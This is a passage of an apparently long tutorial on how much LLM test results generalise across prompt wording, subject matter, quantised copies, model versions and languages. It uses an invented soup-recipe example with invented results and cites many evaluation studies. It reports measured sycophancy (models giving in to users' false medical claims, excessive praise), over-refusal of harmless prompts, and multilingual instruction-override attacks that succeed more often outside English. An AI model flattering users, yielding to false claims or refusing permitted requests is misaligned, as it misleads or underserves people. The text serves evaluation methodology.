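The average pass rate is 80%, the worst is 20% and the spread is 80 points. "Fridge life" failed four times out of five, while the other five variants passed 23 times out of 25. From the average alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that the model fails one user in five, whatever they write.

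She can check whether chance could explain this. If wording made no difference, the six failures would be scattered randomly over the 30 calls. There are C(30,6) = 593,775 ways to place them, and in 9,150 of these, at least four failures fall on the same variant. The probability of such a cluster arising by chance is therefore about 1.5%, so the wording is a likely cause. The difference between four and five passes means very little with so few calls.

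The average also depends on how often people use each wording. If half her users asked about "fridge life", the overall pass rate would be 56% at the observed rates. If only one in fifty did, it would be 91%. Her test gave all six variants equal weight, but she doesn't know whether her users will use them equally often, so she reports the worst variant and the spread beside the average.

The best and worst results of the six are partly luck, though. If all six variants had a true pass rate of 80%, there would be an 84% chance that at least one passed three or fewer of its five runs, and a 91% chance that at least one passed all five. A tester who looked only at the extremes would see a weak wording and a perfect one, even though all six were equally reliable. Before the developer calls "fridge life" a problem, she should send it and the original another twenty times each.

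The same luck makes it misleading to report only the best variant's score. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores models' inventions for novelty, Mistral Large 4 had a mean score of 5.16 with the standard wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five others. Reporting only the 7.97 would make the model look more inventive, but some of the difference may be noise because each of the five rewordings had only ten replies per model.

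The developer can't choose her users' words, but it makes sense for her to try several versions of her own instruction and keep the one that works best. The calls she used to choose it can't also serve as proof of its pass rate, so she needs new calls, preferably on new documents. Sadrieh tested four models and found that the interaction between a phrasing and the particular example accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst on all the examples, so the instruction that works best for the soup recipe may not be the best for a cough syrup leaflet.

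## Changing the subject matter

The soup developer has now sent dozens of requests, but all are about the same lentil soup, so she has sampled only one case from everything users might ask about. Her users will bring medicine leaflets, tenancy agreements and appliance manuals.

If she had repeated the original request 59 times and seen 59 passes, the lower bound on the pass rate would be 95%, but only for this question about this recipe. The repeats may add nothing about documents in general. Suppose a model either always passes or always fails on a given document. The 59 passes then show only that it always passes on the soup recipe, and the lower bound on the share of documents it always passes on is 5%, the same as after one call. Passing once on each of 59 randomly chosen documents would raise that bound to 95%. Few models are this extreme, but she can't tell how close hers comes until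 she tries other documents.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Suppose researchers test whether people read nouns faster than verbs by showing 20 of each to 50 people, and find that they read the nouns 15 milliseconds faster on average. A statistical test that treats only the readers as a sample can show that another 50 people would probably produce the same difference with the same 40 words. But if several of the verbs happen to be unusually long, the difference might disappear with 20 other verbs.

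Clark (1973) named this mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. A factor is a fixed effect if its tested values are the only ones of interest, and a random effect if they are a sample from a larger population. Researchers commit the fallacy when they treat particular words or sentences as fixed but draw conclusions about language in general. They can't avoid it by testing every possible sentence, because there are too many (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008).

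Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, two common tests gave false positives at least ten times too often, so a test meant to give them 5% of the time would give them at least half the time. The brain-imaging paper *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that most researchers would question a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, yet many make the same mistake with the pictures or words they show.

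The fallacy also occurs in tests of language models. Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school maths problems and made 50 new versions of each by changing names and numbers. They reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. But 50 versions of one problem share much of its difficulty, so the 5,000 results are not 5,000 independent pieces of evidence. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models and treated the 100 problems as a sample. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change. The other 12 may still have done slightly worse on the new versions, since 100 problems may be too few to reveal a small drop. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining significant results.

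### Two kinds of accuracy

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate two figures that testers often confuse. Their report, also known as NIST AI 800-3, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. If pᵢ is the pass rate on question i, then

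benchmark accuracy = (1/n) Σ pᵢ, with the sum running over the n questions in the set,

while generalized accuracy is the average of p over the whole population of similar questions. The soup test is a benchmark with n = 1. More repeats measure p₁ more precisely, but they don't reveal the pass rate on any other question.

According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, the error bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A tester can correctly report that one model did better on the benchmark questions without having good evidence that it would do better on another set.

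Generalized accuracy also depends on which questions count as similar. Nobody has a complete list of them to draw from, and people who write their own cases tend to write what comes to mind. To make the wider claim, a tester has to describe the population of similar questions and choose cases that plausibly represent it.

Two sets of questions can need different tests even when models have the same average score on both. In the data NIST describes, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with "Formal Fallacies", the models were more consistent on each individual table question, but their performance varied more from one question to another.

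As an exaggerated example, suppose a model always passes 83 of 100 table questions and always fails the other 17, while it passes each of 100 logic questions 83% of the time. A tester picks one question at random and repeats it ten times. If it is a table question, she has an 83% chance of seeing ten passes and concluding that the model is almost perfect. If it is a logic question, the chance of ten passes is only 16%. Repeating one question can show her that the model is unreliable on logic, but she has to try different table questions to learn that it passes some and fails others.

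### How much the subject can matter

Larsen sent each harmful request 20 times and also compared kinds of request. A request's stability score is the share of its replies that got the most common label for that request, so a score of 1 means the label never changed. Requests that score below 0.8 count as unstable.

| Category | Requests | Mean stability | Unstable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
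| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

A tester who picked a self-harm request would probably see the same decision every time and might assume that the model is as consistent on copyright. Larsen suggests that the model is uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. However, a model that always helped would also score 1.

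The figures are rough. Larsen assigned the categories afterwards by searching for keywords, and 292 of the 876 requests matched none. Larsen doesn't state clearly which model the figures describe, though the wording suggests Llama 3.1 8B. None of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable, but with so few tested, the true rate could be as high as 18%. The first three rows also add up to about 132 unstable requests, while the highest overall figure Larsen reports for one model at this threshold amounts to about 125. Overlapping categories might explain the difference. None of these problems is likely to explain the whole gap between copyright and self-harm.

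In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) used 500 medical questions to measure whether a model sides with a user's false claim instead of the correct answer. They tested five open-weight models in 48 conditions, with ten repeats of each, varying details such as the user's supposed profession. In half the conditions, the prompt included the correct answer.

| Type of question | Questions | Gave in, all trials | Gave in, correct answer in the prompt |
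|---|---|---|---|
| How common a disease is and who is at risk | 45 | 16.6% | 13.7% |
| Symptoms and diagnosis | 93 | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Causes and genetics | 108 | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Treatment | 102 | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Overview and outlook | 152 | 1.8% | 1.1% |

All five rows are about medicine, so even "medical questions" is too broad a label for one result. A false figure for how common a disease is may be harder to recognise than a false symptom.

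The questions mattered more than the models. When users objected after a correct first answer, a question one standard deviation harder than average had about 16 times the usual odds of failure, while a model one standard deviation weaker than average had 5.6 times. If the usual failure rate were 1%, for example, the harder question would raise it to 14% and the weaker model to about 5%. But five models are too few to measure differences between models precisely, and one of the five also judged all the replies.

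Similar differences appear outside medicine. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers roughly 38,000 conversations with the company's online model, sorted into nine domains. An automated grader found excessive agreement or praise in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People also objected to the model's answers more often when discussing relationships (21% of conversations, against 15% elsewhere), and excessive agreement or praise was twice as common when they objected (18% against 9%). At those rates, the extra objections would add only about half a percentage point, so they explain little of the higher rate for relationships.

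The same page gives some reason to expect behaviour to carry over between domains. After Anthropic trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships, the behaviour became less common across all the guidance domains, although the company can't tell how much of the improvement came from that training. A pass on the soup recipe may therefore be weak evidence that the model would pass on a tenancy agreement, but it doesn't show how often it would.

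The behaviour the soup developer wants is rare in one test with patient records. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) includes questions that the patient's history can't answer. Four models handled an average of only 14.8% of these correctly when they received the full history, and 33.5% when a search by meaning selected the relevant parts. A patient's history is much longer than a recipe, so the cause may be the length rather than the medical subject matter. Either way, the developer needs to test long documents if her medical users will bring them.

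A misleading document can also harm answers more in some subjects than in others. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), accuracy on medical questions fell from 65.2% to 50.5% as the amount of misleading text increased, while accuracy on questions about EU law fell from 35.7% to 14.8%.

### Choosing domains and cases

1. Write down the domains in which users will rely on the behaviour, using their real requests if possible. The list is a fixed effect, so the results apply only to the domains on it. A published test can suggest more. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), for example, rewards models for admitting ignorance over guessing, and its six domains include health, law and software engineering. But it tests what a model remembers, so it can't replace a test with documents.

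2. Draw the cases in each domain. Collect more documents than necessary and choose among them at random. Ten leaflets with one question each are better than one leaflet with ten questions, because questions about the same leaflet share its layout and wording. Leave out any document that helped to shape the instruction.

3. Include easy, borderline and negative cases. In an easy case, the document contains nothing close to the answer. In a borderline case, it contains something that a careless reader could mistake for the answer. A negative case contains the answer, like the control recipe with its added sentence. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) creates matched pairs of language puzzles by deleting one example from a solvable puzzle, and the same method works for documents. Read the rest of the document after each deletion, because another sentence may still imply the answer.

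4. Treat the difficulty labels as guesses. On a set of graduate-level science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that the writers had assigned and the difficulty for 22 models.

5. Check the scorer in every domain. In a test of AI tutors, *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), the judges disagreed on 15.2% of cases in economics but only 8.6% in biology. Part of an apparent difference between subjects may come from the scoring.

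6. Report each domain separately, with the number of cases. An overall average can hide which model suits which domain. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) found that models' relative strengths differed between diet, teaching and caregiving.

### Medical, legal and household documents

The developer lists three domains and draws ten new documents in each. She writes one question per document and makes two versions, one with the answer and one without. For half the documents in each domain, the shortened version is an easy case, and for the other half it is borderline. These are some of her cases (all invented):

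| Document and question | Sentence she deletes | What remains | Type after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough syrup leaflet: "Can I drive after a dose?" | "Do not drive for eight hours after a dose." | Nothing about driving or drowsiness | Easy |
| Fever medicine leaflet: "How much should my six-year-old take?" | "Children aged 6 to 11: 5 ml." | "Adults and children over 12: 10 ml." | Borderline |
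| Tenancy agreement for a flat: "May I keep a cat?" | "The tenant may not keep pets." | Nothing about animals | Easy |
| Tenancy agreement for a house: "How much notice do I have to give?" | "The tenant must give one month's notice." | "The landlord must give two months' notice." | Borderline |
| Kettle manual: "How long is the guarantee?" | "The guarantee lasts two years." | Nothing about a guarantee | Easy |
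| Washing machine manual: "How long does the wool programme take?" | "Wool: 40 minutes." | "Cotton: 2 hours." | Borderline |

She decides in advance how to score the borderline cases. "The agreement gives the landlord's notice period but not yours" passes, and "Two months" fails. She then sends each version once at a temperature of 0.7, which takes 60 calls and at least 40 minutes. The results are invented too:

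| Domain | Easy, passes out of 5 | Borderline, passes out of 5 | Negative, passes out of 10 | Lower bound, easy and borderline together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 5 | 4 | 10 | 61% |
| Medical | 5 | 1 | 10 | 30% |
| Legal | 4 | 3 | 7 | 39% |

If she reported only that the model passed 22 (73%) of the 30 cases with a missing answer, readers wouldn't know that it failed four of the five borderline medical cases. A wrong dose for a child could do far more harm than a wrong time for a wool wash, so she doesn't offer the assistant for medicine leaflets yet.

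The difference between domains is uncertain. If household and medical documents were equally difficult, the household documents would still be at least this far ahead about 15% of the time by chance. The difference between easy and borderline cases is clearer. Over all three domains, the model passed 14 of 15 easy cases and 8 of 15 borderline ones. If the two kinds were equally difficult, the easy cases would have a lead at least this large only about 1.8% of the time. She therefore draws more borderline cases next, starting with doses.

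The three failures on negative legal cases are a different problem, because the model missed an answer that was in the agreement. The agreements are her longest documents, so she first compares the token counts with the full text to check whether Ollama cut them short.

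## Changing the model

So far, all the soup developer's results come from running a single 8-bit copy of a model with 8 billion weights on one laptop. Some of her users' computers have less memory, so she wants to give those users a 4-bit copy with the same name. Whether her results apply to the 4-bit copy depends on what "the same model" means.

### What identifies a model

| Part of the identity | Example of a difference |
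|---|---|
| Family | Llama, Qwen or Gemma, which come from different companies |
| Size | Gemma 3 with 1, 4 or 12 billion weights |
| Release | Llama 3.3 or Llama 4 |
| Fine-tune | A base model, or a chat model that someone made from it by further training |
| Quantised copy | The original 16-bit weights, or a copy with 8 or 4 bits per weight |
| Number format | The same weights running in BF16 or in FP16, another 16-bit format |
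| Chat template | Two downloads with identical weights but different templates |

A difference in any row can change the replies, so a validation record needs to include all seven. A tag such as "latest" doesn't guarantee that any of them will stay the same, because the publisher can reassign it to another file.

The digest from the setup checklist, also called a file hash, lets the developer check next year whether she still has the file she tested. It covers only that file, so a chat template stored separately needs its own hash. The hash also doesn't show which number format the engine uses. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that engines convert a published file to whatever format their settings require, so one server may run a model in BF16 and another in FP16.

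### How rounding changes a close decision

Quantisation saves memory by rounding the weights. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, mainly tested a 4-bit format that divides the weights into groups of 64 and allows sixteen values in each group. Suppose the weights in one group range from −0.30 to 0.45. Sixteen values spaced evenly across that range are 0.05 apart, so a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. With 8 bits there are 256 values, about 0.003 apart, and the same weight becomes 0.138.

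Each group also needs 32 bits to record where its values start and how far apart they are. This adds half a bit per weight, for a total of 4.5 bits. The developer's model would take about 4.5 GB in this format, compared with 16 GB at 16 bits.

The rounded weights change the score that the model gives each possible next token before it calculates the probabilities. Du and colleagues give the exact condition for a change in the greedy choice. If token a originally has the highest score z(a), and Δ is the change in a token's score, another token b overtakes a when

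Δ(b) − Δ(a) > z(a) − z(b).

The gap on the right is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities at a temperature of 1. In the earlier invented example, "The" had a probability of 0.412 and "Three" had 0.409, so the gap is 0.007. Between "say" at 0.6 and "mention" at 0.3, it is 0.69. Du and colleagues estimate that switching between BF16 and FP16 typically changes the difference between two scores by about 0.037 in a model with 1.1 billion weights. That is enough to reverse the order of the first pair but far too little to reverse the second. Rounding the weights to 4 bits is much coarser, so it can also reverse wider gaps.

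### Two number formats

Du and colleagues measured how often changing only the number format changes a model's reply. They ran models with 1.1 to 7 billion weights in BF16 and FP16 on the same maths and programming problems, using greedy decoding on the same GPU. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical replies. Between the two formats, 49 to 100% of replies differed, depending on the model and the test. For TinyLlama, the smallest model, 59% of the maths replies and 64 to 70% of the programming replies differed. When both runs used 32-bit arithmetic, all the differences disappeared.

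Much of this happens because the top two candidates for the next token have almost equal scores. On the maths problems where TinyLlama's replies diverged, the median gap between those scores at the point of divergence was about 0.00001, and the gap was exactly zero in 30 of 59 cases. Where the replies agreed, the median gap at a comparable point was 5.9. Recalculating the scores in 32-bit arithmetic whenever the top two were almost tied, which was at most 1.4% of the steps, raised the share of identical maths replies from 41% to 63%.

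A different reply can still contain the same answer. On a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5 3B wrote identical text in BF16 and FP16 only 26.2% of the time, but its programs had the same test result 97.6% of the time. On 100 maths problems, however, 19 of its answers were right in only one format. Nine of these were right in BF16 and ten in FP16, so the overall scores were almost equal, at 27% for BF16 and 28% for FP16.

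Only 2% of Llama 3.2 3B's maths answers changed between right and wrong. The model used its own chat template and solved 66% of the problems, so it is probably a better guide to a model that handles its task well. Most of the tests used one type of GPU, and none used sampling, so they show little about the soup developer's pass rate at a temperature of 0.7.

### Quantised copies can behave differently

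*Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) measured a behaviour close to the one the soup developer cares about, before and after quantisation. Each question comes with a short text and three possible answers, one of which is "unknown". For example, a text might mention a man and a woman at an engineering event, and the question might be which of them is the engineer. "Unknown" is correct if the text doesn't identify the engineer, and choosing the man may then reflect a stereotype, but "unknown" is wrong if the text identifies the woman as the engineer.

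They tested ten models, each in its original form and five quantised forms, with five wordings of the instruction. The largest change came from SmolLM2 1.7B in a form that rounds both the weights and the values passing through the network to 8 bits:

| Measure | Change after quantisation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.4 points (43.3% to 42.9%) |
| Stereotyped answers | −15.1 points |
| "Unknown" when the text lacked the answer | +11.3 points |
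| "Unknown" when the text contained the answer | +16.0 points |

Accuracy barely moved because two large changes almost cancelled out. The quantised model gained about 11 points by correctly choosing "unknown", so it must have lost nearly 12 on questions that the text did answer. If the soup developer tested only documents with missing answers, a copy like this would look like an improvement, but her control cases would reveal the loss.

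Most effects were smaller, and many depended on the wording. Wrong "unknown" answers changed in the same direction under all five wordings in only 13 of the 50 comparisons. The direction also varied between models. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3 1.7B chose "unknown" less often when the text contained the answer, but gave more stereotyped answers.

Refusal rates also changed in different directions in different models. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), models wrongly refused 18.6% of safe requests at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5 0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B, two sizes of the same release.

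Kaya compared 4-bit copies of three models with the originals. One copy was more likely than its original to produce harmful content in one of two test settings. Another helped with fewer harmful requests, but also refused more harmless ones that resembled them. The third showed no significant change. In the 8-bit copies, 3 to 10% of individual verdicts changed in one setting, but the overall rates stayed about the same.

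To test whether any error of that size would have the same effect, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random ones of equal size. The random errors moved the two affected models in both directions, with an average shift close to zero. A 4-bit format from llama.cpp didn't significantly change either model's overall rate. "4-bit" is therefore too vague for a record, because the rounding method also matters. Kaya concludes that testers have to compare each copy with its original.

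Kaya also recommends 8-bit copies where memory allows, since none of them changed a rate significantly after correction for multiple tests. The SmolLM2 result is a reason for caution, although the form tested there also rounds the values passing through the network, unlike Kaya's 8-bit copies.

### Seven models, the same texts

Models from different companies can disagree much more than two copies of one model. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave seven models 1,946 transcripts of company managers answering analysts' questions. Each model scored every transcript on thirteen measures, such as how positive or how specific the answers were. All seven models received the same instructions and ran at temperature 0.

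They divided the variation in the scores into three parts:

score = overall average + effect of the text + effect of the model + remainder.

If one model scores two texts 0.6 and 0.8 and another scores them 0.2 and 0.4, the difference between the texts is the same for both models, and the 0.4 gap between the models' scores is an effect of the model. If the second model scores them 0.8 and 0.6 instead, the ranking of the texts is reversed, and that reversal is part of the remainder.

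| Source of variation | Average over 13 measures |
|---|---|
| Differences between texts that the models agreed on | 34.4% |
| Some models scoring higher than others overall | 33.4% |
| Remainder, including models reading particular texts differently | 32.2% |

Only about a third of the variation came from the texts. The share was 74% for positive or negative tone, but only 4% for a measure that required models to count specific details, such as names and dates, and divide by the number of words. The models couldn't apply this precise rule consistently. The median count ranged from 12 details with one model to 100 with another, and some models' word totals were about a tenth of the true figure.

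One of the disagreements resembles the soup question. The instructions were to score a text zero if it made no explicit reference to political risk. Two models gave zero to more than 99% of the transcripts, while the other five found some political risk in 12 to 42% of them. On one transcript, a model gave 0.75 because managers had discussed tariffs, while another mentioned the same discussion and gave 0. Models could similarly disagree about whether a sentence in a tenancy agreement answers a tenant's question.

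Asking the models how confident they were didn't identify which answers were safer to rely on. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.52, and it fell to 0.48 when both were at least as confident as usual. Boustanifar and Mansouri used inexpensive models from late 2025; newer, more capable ones disagreed less, but still substantially. Scores on a scale also leave more room for disagreement than a pass or fail, so the soup test may vary less between models.

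### New versions

A new version from the same company can also change the results. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve hosted models score 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. The study included five version changes, and the average score shifted every time by more than chance could explain:

| Change | Shift in the average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
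| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Sonnet gave higher scores after one update and much lower scores after the next. A school that switched to version 4.6 between two terms would have seen its average drop by 133 points even if the pupils wrote equally well in both.

In simulations, scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions of the model detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

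Because the models ran on a hosted service, Sunkavalli couldn't tell whether a shift came from a change in the weights or in the software around them. The provider also withdrew access to Sonnet 4 during the study. The soup developer is better off, because nobody can change or withdraw a file she keeps on her own disk.

### Testing the 4-bit copy

1. Name the exact artefact. Record all seven parts of its identity, including the quantisation method, and the hashes of its files. For a hosted model, record the most specific version name available and the dates of the calls.

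2. Test every artefact that users will run. If some users get the 8-bit copy and others the 4-bit one, each copy needs its own results.

3. Treat a new release as untested. Results from the old one can help to choose cases, but they don't count towards the new model's pass rate. Keep the old file until the new one has passed.

4. Keep a fixed set of cases, with and without the answer in the document, and rerun it after every change. Compare the verdicts case by case as well as the totals. As before, don't use these cases to improve the instruction.

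The developer already has a suitable set, the 30 documents from her test of different subjects, each with and without the answer. She sends the same 60 requests to the 4-bit copy (the results are invented):

| Cases | 8-bit passes | 4-bit passes | Changed from fail to pass | Changed from pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer missing | 22 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Answer present | 27 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 1 | 8 |

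The total drops from 49 to 46, but the 4-bit copy seems more likely to miss an answer that is in the document. If the two copies were equally reliable, a change in either direction would be equally likely. Nine changes would then split 8 to 1 or more unevenly only 3.9% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the second row. Six changes would split 5 to 1 or more unevenly 22% of the time, so the improvement in the first row may be luck. She doesn't release this copy and instead tries one made with a different quantisation method.

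### From a small local model to a larger or hosted one

The developer may later want to use a much larger model, or one that a company hosts. Some evidence suggests that a larger model would do at least as well. In all three families that Paxton and colleagues tested, accuracy rose with size, from 49% to 89% in Qwen3 and from 39% to 92% in Gemma 3. If a small model can point out that a recipe gives no storage time, a larger one from the same family probably can too.

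But higher accuracy doesn't guarantee the behaviour she wants. The same study found no simple relationship between model size and stereotyped answers. A larger model may also contain more information about storing soup and be more likely to add a helpful estimate, which is a failure under her rule.

A small model's failure is even weaker evidence about a larger one. The smallest SmolLM2 model got 32% of the three-option questions right, about what guessing would achieve, so its mistakes are of little use for predicting how a model that can do the task will perform.

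When the model changes, the difficult cases may change less than the pass rate. In the medical test by Ping and colleagues, the choice of question mattered more than the choice of model. If the same is true for the developer's documents, she can use her local model to look for difficult cases, unclear questions and scoring errors before she pays for hosted calls.

A hosted model with the same name and size as her local one may use a different number format or engine, and she can't hash its weights to check that they match. She needs to run the 60 requests on the hosted service before her users start using it, and again at regular intervals, because the provider may change the model without changing its name.

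## Changing the language

Every call so far has been in English. The soup developer now wants to offer her assistant in Polish and Latvian, and she can't assume that her English results apply to those languages.

### Why the behaviour may not carry over

Models learn from far less text in most languages than in English. French is one of the better-supplied languages, yet it makes up only 4.3% of the pages in Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, according to *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a report by AI safety institutes and other government bodies. The number of speakers doesn't reliably predict how well models support a language. Telugu has the 18th most speakers in the world, but the report found no large model that lists it as supported.

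Developers mostly use English examples to train behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. A model that writes good Latvian may therefore fail to show, in Latvian, a behaviour it learned from English examples.

The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, can add to the problem. It usually has a single token for a common English word but may have to split a word in another script into many. The Telugu word for soup, "సూప్", takes up 12 bytes in the standard encoding, compared with four for "soup". A tokeniser that fell back on single bytes would use 12 tokens for the Telugu word. Text with more tokens takes longer to process and reaches the limits on context and reply length sooner, so a contract that fits in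 the context in English may not fit in Telugu.

The model may also reply in the wrong language. In the joint exercise, 62% of the replies to one set of Japanese prompts were in English, and one model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Neither model often replied fully in Cantonese, and one answered half of those prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin. A correct reply in English is useless to someone who reads only Telugu, but a scorer that checks only the content will pass it.

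### Ten languages and five kinds of harm

Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part in the exercise. They tested two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

Of the 699 prompts in the full set, 251 were attempts to make the model ignore its instructions, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some languages were tested with only part of the set. A reply was acceptable if it did not enable or encourage the harm.

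On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's (the report doesn't identify which model is which). Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English result.

The gap depended heavily on the kind of harm. Protection was weakest against attempts to override the model's instructions. In a test by the Japanese team, these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The Korean team found 98 attacks that worked only in Korean and 29 that worked only in English. For privacy, however, English trailed the best other language by about 8% with one model and 14% with the other.

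An average can hide such differences. The overall gap between French and English was only about 1%, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of questions about private information and 8 to 10 points worse on attempts to override their instructions.

A third model also scored the replies, and its verdicts differed from people's in 18.9% of cases for Japanese, 15.0% for Telugu and 10.6% for Mandarin. In one set of 800 Japanese replies, it passed 59 of the 111 that people found unacceptable and failed none that people accepted. Without the human check, one model's share of acceptable replies would have been 90% instead of 80%, and most of a gap between Japanese and English could have disappeared.

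In Farsi, the scorer detected refusals only at the beginning of a reply, but Farsi refusals often start with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt "no" can seem impolite. A Polish reply to the soup question might likewise describe the recipe before stating that it gives no storage time.

Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. The results come from one run per language, after a few consistency checks, and most languages had few human reviewers. Some Telugu replies counted as harmless only because they were unrelated to the question. The soup test has the same weakness without its control recipe.

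### Twelve South Asian languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports an apparently much larger effect. The team wrote 500 English prompts, 125 of them harmless, about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. Native speakers translated them into 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Ten models answered at a temperature of 0.3, and GPT-4o labelled each reply as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

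For the same model and prompt, all twelve languages received the same label only 12.8% of the time. If each language independently received a prompt's usual label 84% of the time, all twelve would do so in only about 12% of cases (0.84¹²), so the low figure doesn't mean that switching from Hindi to Tamil changes the label nearly nine times in ten. Less strict measures give higher figures. On harmful prompts, majority agreement was 63.3%, and the models' individual consistency scores ranged from 58% for Mistral 7B to 85% for Grok-3.

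The study also does not report repeated runs in the same language, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance. In Larsen's tests, which used different labels, 10 to 18% of requests changed label over five identical runs at the same temperature.

The labels may also have added to the disagreement. GPT-4o's instructions count an appropriate refusal as safe but also provide a separate label for refusals, so the same refusal could receive either label. Replies were also limited to 200 tokens, which allows fewer words in a language that needs more tokens per word. In one published example, GPT-4o labelled a Kannada reply ambiguous partly because it was incomplete.

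Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked for tokeniser problems by running 5,000 of the prompts through the tokenisers of IndicBERT and XLM-R. They found no unknown tokens, and averages of 1.33 and 1.47 tokens per word. But neither model was among the ten tested, so the check doesn't show how those ten split the same words.

Some differences are still too large to be due to chance. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, 30.4% in Bengali and 24.0% in Odia. Someone who tested only harmful prompts might have mistaken the Punjabi refusals for good safety.

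### Does training in English carry over?

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this directly. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which someone had removed most of the refusal behaviour, then used examples in different languages to train them to refuse again. Their test, RefusEU, has 1,400 harmful questions in each of 12 European languages. They call English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian low-resource.

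The table shows the average share of questions that received a harmful reply:

| Version | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Refusals removed | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| Retrained in English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained in all 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

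Much of the effect of the English training carried over. In the larger model, it cut harmful replies in the low-resource languages from 68.7% to 9.1%. But that rate was still more than ten times the rate after training in all 12 languages, and the rate for Slovenian was 19.8%. The 12-language version also had twelve times as many training examples, which may explain part of its advantage. Quantity doesn't explain all of it, because training on six times as many examples in the high-resource languages still left a rate of 5.2% in the other languages.

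The smaller model's results seem to contradict this, since English-only training worked better in the low-resource languages than training in all 12. However, it made the model much less likely to reply in the language of the question, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, never exceeded a 2% rate of harmful replies, but it almost always refused in English with the same sentence. Both models would score very highly on a test that measured only safety.

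Low-resource languages also differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show. The original 8B model gave harmful replies to 2.3% of the Polish questions and 34.6% of the Latvian ones. If the soup developer's model is similar, she can infer little about Latvian from a good result in Polish.

The questions are synthetic, and models did the scoring, which may be less reliable in some languages. For each language, a researcher reviewed 100 of the dataset's harmful example replies that at least one scoring model had marked unsafe. The researcher judged 93 of the English replies dangerous, but only 57 of the German ones. The German replies had been machine-translated, so either the scoring or the translation could explain the gap.

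### Why the reported gaps differ

The three studies measure different things. Vij and colleagues compare average rates, so a prompt that does better in French can cancel out one that does worse. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's strictest measure counts a prompt as inconsistent if its label differs in even one of twelve languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues count only harmful replies, and in the original models the size of the gap depended on model size. One model could therefore have average rates within 15% of each other even if its labels matched across all twelve languages for only 12.8% of prompts.

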